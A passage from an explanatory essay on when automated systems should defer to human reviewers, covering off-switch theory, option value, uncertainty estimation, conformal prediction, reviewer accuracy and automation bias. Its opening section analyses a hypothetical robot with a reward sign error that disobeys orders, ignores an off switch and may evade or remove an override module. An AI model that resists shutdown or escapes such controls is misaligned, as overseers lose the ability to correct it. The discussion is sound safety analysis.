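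Carey's main example is a sign error. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a plus where it should have a minus, so the robot treats a large loss as a large gain. Independently, there is a 50% chance that the person's preferences make the action harmful. In the 5% of cases where both are true, the robot takes the action regardless of its orders and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so no strategy they choose makes the robot worth using.

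Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing, because the robot wrongly calculates that shutting down would forfeit a gain. Learning more about the person's preferences doesn't correct the sign error in that calculation. The earlier theorems don't cover this robot because they assume that it interprets evidence about those preferences correctly. A deferral rule that relies on the system's uncertainty about its objective therefore has much the same weakness as one that relies on its uncertainty about the answer, since it works only if the system is uncertain about the thing that is actually wrong.

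Carey responds by taking shutdown out of the robot's calculation. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can first order a safe action worth 1 and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the reward function is right and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9.

The hard-coded switch works only if the robot can't avoid the state in which the switch operates. If it can, as an agent that exceeds its authority might, the original loss returns. Carey considers compensating the robot with reward for what it gives up by shutting down, but its behaviour then depends on trivial details, such as whether avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse or better off. He argues for a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the rest contains large errors. The system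 must also have no incentive to remove the module, and he leaves open how to ensure that.

This is easier for a bank, because a fraud model cannot alter the software around it. The bank can add a fixed rule that sends certain blocked payments to an analyst, whatever the model's score. The rule catches only the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated, but it doesn't depend on the model having the right objective.

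### Waiting before an irreversible step

Information about the right objective may also arrive over time, without anyone having to ask for it. Economists have studied this since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), on whether to develop land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth undeveloped.

Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest. Clearing it now yields 10 this year and 120 next year. Keeping it yields nothing this year, and next year the forest will be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability. On average that is 110, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing it now, by 130 to 110. But if the owner will know the forest's value by next year, waiting is better. The owner can then keep the forest if it is worth 200, or clear it for 120 if it is worth only 20, which yields 160 on average.

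The quasi-option value is the value of being able to use that information:

E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear]) = 160 − 120 = 40.

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) derives this form from the original model. The off-switch gain has the same form, with the person's veto in place of next year's news. The owner must subtract the 10 lost by not clearing this year from the 40, so waiting is better by 30. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning if one preserves the forest (here 40) from the net value of preserving it (here 30).

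The calculation uses expected values, so it justifies waiting even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. But OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. In the forest example, an owner who learned nothing by next year would get 120 from waiting, 10 less than from clearing at once.

The owner must also still be able to act on what they learn. Suppose the developer's offer expires this year, so keeping the forest is as final as clearing it. The owner will still find out what the forest is worth, but too late to change the decision. The quasi-option value falls from 40 to zero, and clearing now becomes the better choice, worth 130 compared with 110 for keeping the forest.

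Fisher and Hanemann (1986) give the general rule in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. The correction to an ordinary cost-benefit comparison is the value of later information if one acts now, minus its value if one does not. Information has no value if it can't change a later decision, so both terms are zero when both choices are final. If only inaction is final, the correction favours acting. In their example of a polluted lake, a regulator can relax pollution controls later but may be unable to bring back trout lost without them. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, the correction can go either way.

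They add that being able to reverse a decision matters only if reversing it could ever be worthwhile. A bank can release a held payment at any time, but doing so is of little use once the customer has left the petrol station.

Some written rules for AI systems favor waiting. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome to reduce the risk of irreversible harm, partly because people can usually revisit missed opportunities. This goes further than quasi-option value, which never justifies accepting a worse expected outcome. The argument about missed opportunities fails where stopping itself causes harm.

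### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

A system that acts thousands of times cannot ask a person about every step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely it can ask and still stay safe. In each round, an agent receives an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor and takes the mentor's action. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a vehicle crash.

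The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of its chances in each round. This is far stricter than an average, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus the agent's. Ideally, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question would approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

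In general, no algorithm can both ask the mentor rarely and keep regret low. As the share of rounds with a question approaches zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so that a question about one section gives no information about the others. Because there are more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from each wrong guess accumulate.

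Plaut and colleagues avoid this result with two main assumptions. The first is local generalization: advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar case, and the extra risk from reusing it is at most a constant times the distance between the two cases. The second is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The model also has no queue, because the mentor always answers in time for the current round.

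Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answer, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever the policy it is following selects an action for an input far from every stored case in which the mentor took that action. This limits how bad each mistake can be. Under the assumptions, regret and the share of rounds with a query both go to zero.

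The share of rounds in which the system asks a question may go to zero very slowly. If one number describes each input, the bound on this share falls roughly as the sixth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many rounds. With ten numbers per input, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many. Real systems may do better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that a hospital's software would need little supervision within its working life.

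The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be about as reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) had proposed a Bayesian agent that leaves exploration to a mentor who need not be near optimal. Such agents need a prior that includes the true state of the world, and their calculations are often intractable. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the newer approach to settings where an action changes the situations that follow, perhaps permanently, and show that the agent can still earn high reward while asking for help less and less often.

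The agent in the 2024 model never observes its score, so its behaviour doesn't depend on anyone having written down the right objective. It does depend on the similarity measure, because cases that are close by that measure must also be close in what would be safe. If the objective omits stranded customers, the similarity measure could easily omit them too.

An agent that rarely asks questions must therefore learn from each answer what is safe in similar cases as well as in the current one. Otherwise it would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible to guarantee with few questions, even for policies that are otherwise learnable. If an analyst approves a payment because it is a small fuel purchase late at night, the software can apply her answer to other such purchases. But if she approves it because she phoned the customer, the software can learn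 almost nothing from her answer about the next payment.

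## Detecting the cases a model is likely to get wrong

To apply a deferral threshold, a system must estimate its chance of error on each case. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so designers use a signal they can compute, such as the probability the model assigns to its top prediction, the disagreement among several models, or the case's distance from the training data.

When a bank hands over a fixed number of payments to people, only the order of the uncertainty scores matters. A common measure of the order's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct decision. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

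### Top probability, disagreement and distance

A neural network classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Raw scores of 3 for "fraud" and 1 for "honest" become 88% and 12%. The simplest signal of how likely the classifier is to be wrong is the top share. Here it is 88%, which implies a 12% chance of error.

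Using a model's highest class probability as a confidence signal takes almost no extra compute, but the probabilities add up to 1 for any input. A payment unlike anything in the training data can still produce raw scores that are far apart, and the highest probability will then be close to 100%.

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Five estimates of a 50% chance of fraud can have the same average as five that range from 10% to 90%, but the wide range suggests that the training data contained too few similar payments to determine the probability. The main drawback is that training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one.

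Distance signals measure how far a case lies from the training data, often using the network's internal representation, a list of numbers it computes just before the raw scores. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a novelty check can also run as a separate filter before the classifier, so it works with any classifier. But such a filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it would pass an ambiguous payment that resembles thousands of others.

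*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared these signals on a network that classified small photographs with 93% accuracy. Top probability had an AUROC of 0.923, and distance had 0.822. Combining distance with two probability-based signals gave 0.881, so adding distance made the ranking worse. However, Gogulapati trained only one network and tested it only on clean images from the same source as the training data, where a novelty signal has little to detect.

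### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, and the system can use the size of the set to decide whether to defer. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, describe a version for two possible answers. With a 90% target, it works like this:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model did not train on, say 999 past payments.
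2. Score each payment as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (999 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 900th. Call it q.
4. For a new payment, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible answer, and put the answer in the set if the result is at most q.
5. Act if the set holds exactly one answer, and defer otherwise.

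If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. The system blocks a payment with a 90% fraud probability because "fraud" is the only answer in the set. At 60%, both answers qualify and the payment goes to an analyst. If q is 0.35, an answer needs a probability of at least 65%, so the set for the 60% payment is empty. Singh and colleagues also defer cases with an empty set.

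The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 90% if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The new payment's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions among the old and new scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, although a poor model tends to defer more cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the technique as making no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

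The error rate on the payments the system decides itself can still exceed 10%. Suppose that out of 1,000 payments, 900 have sets that contain the correct answer, and 300 have sets that contain both answers. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all 100 misses are among the other 700 payments. If none of those 700 sets is empty, the system decides all 700 payments and gets 100 wrong, or about 14%. A bank that wants to limit selective risk needs a method that bounds it directly, like the one from Geifman and El-Yaniv.

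The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the procedure can meet its overall target even if its sets omit the correct answer for most cases in a rare class, such as fraud. Singh and colleagues tested 15 datasets with a rare class, including card fraud and truck failures. With a 90% target, the sets contained the correct answer for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. This happens because common cases make up most of the calibration data and largely determine q.

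Calculating a separate q for each class raised that figure to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases deferred from 12.5% to 38.3%. A bank would need about three times as many reviews to protect the rare class this way.

Separate values of q work for a few classes that the designer can list in advance, but they can't provide a guarantee for every possible kind of case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that such a guarantee is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions.

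### Uncertainty that a reviewer cannot resolve

A lender's software might estimate a 50% chance of default for two loan applicants. One has an unusual job, and a payslip would resolve most of the uncertainty. The other will repay unless her employer closes next year, which nobody can predict. Researchers call uncertainty from limited knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from inherent noise aleatoric.

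Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5, and the software has a 50% chance of getting each application wrong. If the payslip reduces the reviewer's chance of error to 20%, deferring the first application has an expected cost of 25, compared with 50 for deciding at once. The reviewer also has a 50% chance of getting the second application wrong, so deferring it has an expected cost of 55 and makes the applicant wait longer for a decision that is no more accurate.

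The top probability is the same for both applicants. Ensemble disagreement helps to identify cases where more training data would reduce the uncertainty, but if five models all give 50%, it might be that none of them were given the payslip. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe models whose form doesn't fit the problem, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. More data won't correct that error, and five such models would probably all make it, though a person might not.

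No signal computed from the recorded data can show whether facts outside the data would settle a case. The lender has to check how accurate reviewers were on similar past cases, and stop deferring the kinds of cases where reviewers were no more accurate than the software.

### When low confidence does not mean low accuracy

Abstaining on low-confidence cases improves accuracy only if the system is less accurate on those cases than on the rest. Doku gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ranking systems under which raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases. For any two confidence levels, average accuracy on the cases between them must be no higher than on the cases at or above the higher level. Doku calls a band that breaks this rule an inversion zone. Raising the threshold through such a zone lowers average accuracy because it removes cases on which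 the system is more accurate than on those that remain.

Doku acknowledges that the mathematics is simple. Designers can use it as a check before deployment by grouping held-out cases by confidence and comparing the groups' accuracy. In a test on 10,000 hospital stays, a model had to assign each patient to one of 12 care pathways. Its accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. The data passed the check, but at a confidence threshold of 0.8 the system would decide only 3% of cases, with 93% accuracy, and leave the rest to people.

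According to Doku, whether the condition holds depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Doku tested this on 100,000 film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For users the model had never seen, the typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 stars as the system abstained on more predictions, up to 25%. The uncertainty in this test came from missing data, which a count of ratings measures fairly well.

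The results were different when the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones. The typical error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 stars when the model abstained on 10% of cases, but rose to 1.035 when it abstained on 25%, which was worse than not abstaining. A long history of ratings doesn't show whether a viewer's taste has since changed.

Using recent ratings to update the thresholds did not help, because the count had ranked the cases wrongly and a new threshold does not change the ranking. Disagreement among five models was a better signal. Using it to decide when to abstain reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001 stars, although the error rose slightly at one point. A score based on the recency of the ratings also helped, but adding the counts back to it made abstention harmful again.

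These differences are small, and the evidence of failure over time comes from this one dataset, with no live trial. Inversions can also have a simpler cause, such as the choice of confidence score. On an advertising dataset, a hand-tuned score produced an inversion that disappeared when Doku trained a model on the same features.

### When the data change

Larger changes in the data can make top probability a poor detector of errors. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that find names, such as those of companies, in financial text. On text similar to the training data, one model's top probability detected errors with an AUROC of 0.922. This fell to 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. The AUROC for a small generative language model was lower on the familiar text, at 0.801, but fell only to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. A designer who compared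 the two signals only on familiar text would have picked the one that did worse on news and tweets.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into an internal representation. The study added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to satellite and aerial images at five levels of severity. As the images got worse, the accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions shrank to zero. For the most overconfident encoders, abstaining reduced accuracy.

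Temperature scaling did little to correct the probabilities. It divides the raw scores by a constant, which the designer chooses using clean data. At the middle level of cloud, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for encoders trained on satellite images was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped somewhat, but at the highest level of cloud they made one encoder's calibration worse.

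*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also finds that temperature scaling has limited value for abstention, even on unchanged photographs. It improved calibration there but not the choice of which cases to answer, whereas ensembles improved that choice by ranking the cases differently. The paper also included a cancer-detection test on data from a different hospital system. It concludes that selective classifiers become confidently wrong as data change, and recommends combining abstention with a better ranking signal or a separate check for such changes.

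Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders trained on satellite images produced similar representations for clear and degraded versions of the same scene. They suggest that this explains the confident errors on such images, because the representations gave the classifier little information about the degradation, so its confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell. Their evidence is correlational, and one encoder was the least overconfident of all even though its representations barely changed.

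They propose using the representation itself as a warning sign, for example by measuring its distance from the training data. Gogulapati tested only clean images, so those results don't count against the proposal. But if an encoder's representation barely changes when an image degrades, its distance from the training data probably won't grow much either.

Changed data also break the exchangeability assumption, so the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds. A bank may find it easier to detect a change across thousands of payments than in any single one. If the mix of shops and amounts suddenly shifts, for instance, staff could check a random sample of the payments the software decided, including high-confidence ones. They could then defer more cases until they have recalibrated or retrained the model.

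### Groups for whom confidence is less informative

A signal can work well on average and still fail for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading associations. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may be undiagnosed and untreated.

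Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the misleading feature, such as patients with fluid but no tube or other support device. They trained ordinary models without the group labels, then measured accuracy in each group as they raised the confidence threshold.

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often gained little. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate therefore rose from about one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times. On a task to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. The other three datasets, including the X-rays, had mixed results.

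Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy for a group if the model is wrong about most of the group's members. Suppose a model is right about 40 of the 100 patients in a group. It is confident about 55 of the 100, and right about 15 of those 55. If it abstains on the other 45, its accuracy on the patients it still decides on is 27%, down from 40% for the whole group, because it hands over 25 of the 40 cases it had right.

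Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. They give each case a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Their result applies to any group whose margins are symmetric around their mean and meet a shape condition that the normal distribution satisfies. As the model abstains more on such a group, its accuracy on the cases it still answers never falls if it started with at least half the group right, and never rises if it started below half.

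They also checked whether the worst group's results simply reflected its lower starting accuracy. For each threshold, they built a comparison that kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than this comparison did, so their abstentions favoured groups that already had higher accuracy.

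The study covers only the cases the system decides. A group whose cases are often deferred might do better overall if good reviewers handle them, though its members would also wait more often. Even so, a hospital that checks only average selective risk could miss the system's confident errors on patients without tubes.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues tested training the model to minimise its loss on whichever group it handles worst. This made initial accuracy more similar across groups, and abstention then consistently improved accuracy for the worst group. Small gaps remained on the X-rays and one other dataset. The method requires group labels during training, so the hospital would first have to recognise that patients without tubes are a group worth labelling.

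## How well people decide the cases handed to them

Even when a system hands the right cases to a person, the results may not improve, because the person may decide no better than the software would have. In an incident in Austin, Texas, the person's answer made things worse.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo taxi approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Michigan. The agent replied "No", and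 the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and there was no crash.

The car's fallback was to wait where it was, which was also the right decision. If the agent had taken longer to reply, the bus might have finished loading and nothing would have gone wrong.

The preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The agent might have had a poor view of the bus, too little time or too little training, and each would need a different remedy. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

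The incident was one of many. Waymo told regulators that it had finished a software fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before this incident. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) describes a review of the fix that the US road safety regulator opened in November 2026. Most of the incidents the regulator had counted happened after the fix, although Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The counts do not separate cases where a remote agent answered from those where the software acted alone, so they cannot show how often agents answer wrongly.

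Even a low error rate could matter because Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, a figure its chief safety officer gave reporters, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If 1,000 of those encounters led to a question and agents got 1% of the answers wrong, they would give ten wrong answers a week.

A system can limit the damage by treating the answer as evidence to combine with its own estimate. Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. In 1,000 situations like this, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 95. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32%, are wrong. Waiting takes about a minute and passing could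 kill a child, so the car should stay put and perhaps ask a second agent. If the software's estimate had been 50%, only 5% of the "No" answers would be wrong.

Software that discounts its reviewers whenever it is confident is hard to correct when it is confidently wrong. A simple compromise is possible at a bus stop, where waiting needlessly is a much less serious mistake than driving on too soon. The car could accept a single "Yes, keep waiting" but require more evidence before accepting a "No".

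### Do people and machines do better together?

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for it in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

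So a bank whose analysts decide everything would probably gain by giving them software, but one that already leaves every decision to software might lose by giving analysts the final say.

The results behind this average also differed greatly between tasks. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or a confidence score made no reliable difference.

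In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's output as advice and decided every case. Deferral divides the cases between person and machine, and only three experiments assigned each a separate part of the work in advance. Their average result was positive, but much too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against assuming that people improve whatever they review, but it tells us little about deferral.

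Even careful reviewers can add more errors than they correct. When there are only two possible answers, overriding the software reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. For example, the software's best guess would be wrong on 155 of the bank's 500 deferred payments. Suppose the analysts see that guess and override it on 120 payments. If 70 of the overrides are right and 50 are wrong, errors fall from 155 to 135. If 50 are right and 70 are wrong, errors rise to 175, even though the analysts have caught almost a third of the software's mistakes. A bank that counted only the mistakes its analysts caught would not notice this increase.

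### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

Two studies of professionals at work reached opposite results about overrides.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. They hear the allegation, can look up the family's records, and see a risk score calculated from those records. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and checked whether screeners, who had not been told which scores were faulty, treated those scores differently.

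Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the risk score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where the default was to investigate and they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study measured error against the corrected score, not against what later happened to the child, so it shows that screeners noticed faults in the software but not that their final decisions were right.

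A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The screeners' actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they believed the algorithm missed.

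The results for bail judges are much less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant before trial and can override it. Their accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, so some judges released more defendants than others even though they saw similar ones. Angelova and colleagues used these differences in release rates to estimate the missing outcomes.

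"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Accuracy meant predicting whether a defendant would commit misconduct before trial, so a judge who gave weight to something else, such as a defendant's sick child, might look less accurate without having made a mistake.

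The two studies may have reached different results because the algorithm in Allegheny County was malfunctioning, while the one in the bail study was working as designed. The Allegheny County screeners could see other facts that didn't fit the faulty scores, but a judge could improve on the bail algorithm only by predicting behaviour better than it did. People may be quite good at noticing that software has broken down and still poor at outperforming it when it works. Two studies can't establish this, but if it is true, a system that defers only its uncertain cases would miss some errors that people could catch. A fault in the inputs can produce a confident wrong score, and the system would never send that score to a person.

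### Information, authority and feedback

Good overrides differ from bad ones most clearly in their use of information the machine lacks. Angelova and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the successful judges relied more on relevant facts outside the algorithm's data, while the less successful ones overreacted more to highly salient events. A striking detail can be informative and still deserve little weight, especially if it is already included in the algorithm's prediction.

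An analyst who sees the same fields as the software can add only her own judgment, so a deferral design should give reviewers a way to find out more, such as a phone call to the customer. The remote agent in Michigan could presumably see only what the car transmitted, but the answer would have been obvious to someone standing on the pavement in Austin.

Authority matters too, but it helps only when people also have information. Allegheny's screeners needed approval for some overrides and still overrode the score when it was wrong. The agent in Michigan had complete authority, since the car acted on a one-word answer, but this only made the mistake more consequential. Time and training are harder to assess because neither study varied them independently. Reviewers probably need both to use the extra information at all, and overloaded reviewers have less of each.

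Reviewers also need feedback to improve, and many get very little. An analyst who blocks a payment, or a judge who detains a defendant, often never finds out whether that was a mistake. Reviewers do find out about the opposite mistake, such as approving a fraudulent payment, so feedback can teach them to be too strict. A bank could correct for this by mixing old payments with known outcomes into the ones analysts review, then telling them how they did.

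Such records would also show which reviewers are good at overriding. In the bail study, the best 10% of judges differed greatly from the rest, so a court might gain more by choosing who may override than by training everyone. Identifying good reviewers takes a lot of data. An analyst who was right on 30 of 50 overrides has a success rate of 60%, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so she may be no better than chance. Ruling that out with the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 100 overrides at the same success rate.

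### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), student volunteers monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. All of them also had other instruments that were always correct. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it, apparently because they relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves.

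Even professionals who know they are responsible for the outcome can follow discriminatory recommendations. In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The professionals were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so having a person in charge did not prevent the discrimination. A reviewer who looks at cases one at a time will struggle to notice that a system favours one group, because the pattern appears only across many decisions.

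The effort required to disagree also affects how well people decide. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI's annotations. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those favourable to it, and this attitude predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. If a bank's analysts can approve a payment with one click but must write a paragraph to block it, the extra work will make them more likely to approve it.

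An analyst who reviews only deferred cases meets errors more often than one who approves every output, which helps because rare things are hard to spot. The software gets 250 of the bank's 10,000 payments wrong, so an analyst who approved every payment would meet an error once in 40 cases. Among the 500 deferred payments, she meets one about every three cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. They missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half the images, and 30% when it was present in 1%. Similar problems occur when people approve a software agent's requests all day.

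### Whether to show the machine's guess

When a system defers a case, its designer must choose whether to show people the system's prediction anyway. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this choice in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras. They built a system that deferred the photographs on which its predictions were unreliable, then independently varied whether they told people that the system had deferred a photograph and whether they showed them its prediction.

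Bondi and colleagues found that people were most accurate when they knew the system had deferred but didn't see its prediction. This is probably because the predictions on deferred cases are unusually poor, so seeing them pulls people towards wrong answers, while knowing that a photograph was difficult for the system may encourage a closer look. Their main point was that people's accuracy changes with what they learn about the deferral and the prediction. But most deferral methods estimate a person's error rate from decisions the person made alone, then assume that it stays the same when the person works with the system.

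Wildlife photographs mostly test perception. In other tasks, hiding all the information the software uses would be a mistake. An analyst reviewing a payment needs to see that the card was used in two countries within an hour. The bank can show her this without adding that the software rates the payment as more likely fraud than not.

Alternatively, the bank could show the system's guess only after the reviewer has committed to an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Because the reviewer answers before seeing the guess, the bank also gets two independent opinions and can seek a third when they disagree.

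### Losing the skill to decide

Reviewers need practice, and automation removes much of it. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators do a task by hand less often as the automatic system becomes more reliable, yet designers rely on them to take over in the hardest situations.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' skill at handling the controls was mostly intact, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer's display or recognising an instrument failure. Deferring to people depends more on these thinking skills than on manual dexterity.

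Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, both before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

Deferral changes which cases people see as well as how many. If software decides the easy 95% of payments, a new analyst never sees ordinary honest payments and has nothing to compare the odd ones with. Random checks of the payments that the software decides would keep analysts in practice and also help to detect changes in the data. If each review costs 5, reviewing an extra 100 payments a day costs 500, as much as five errors at the earlier price of 100 each.

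### What the law requires of a human reviewer

The protections in European data protection law mostly depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, people can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision, as under the UK Act.

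Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement, which gives organizations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. European regulators' guidance tries to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

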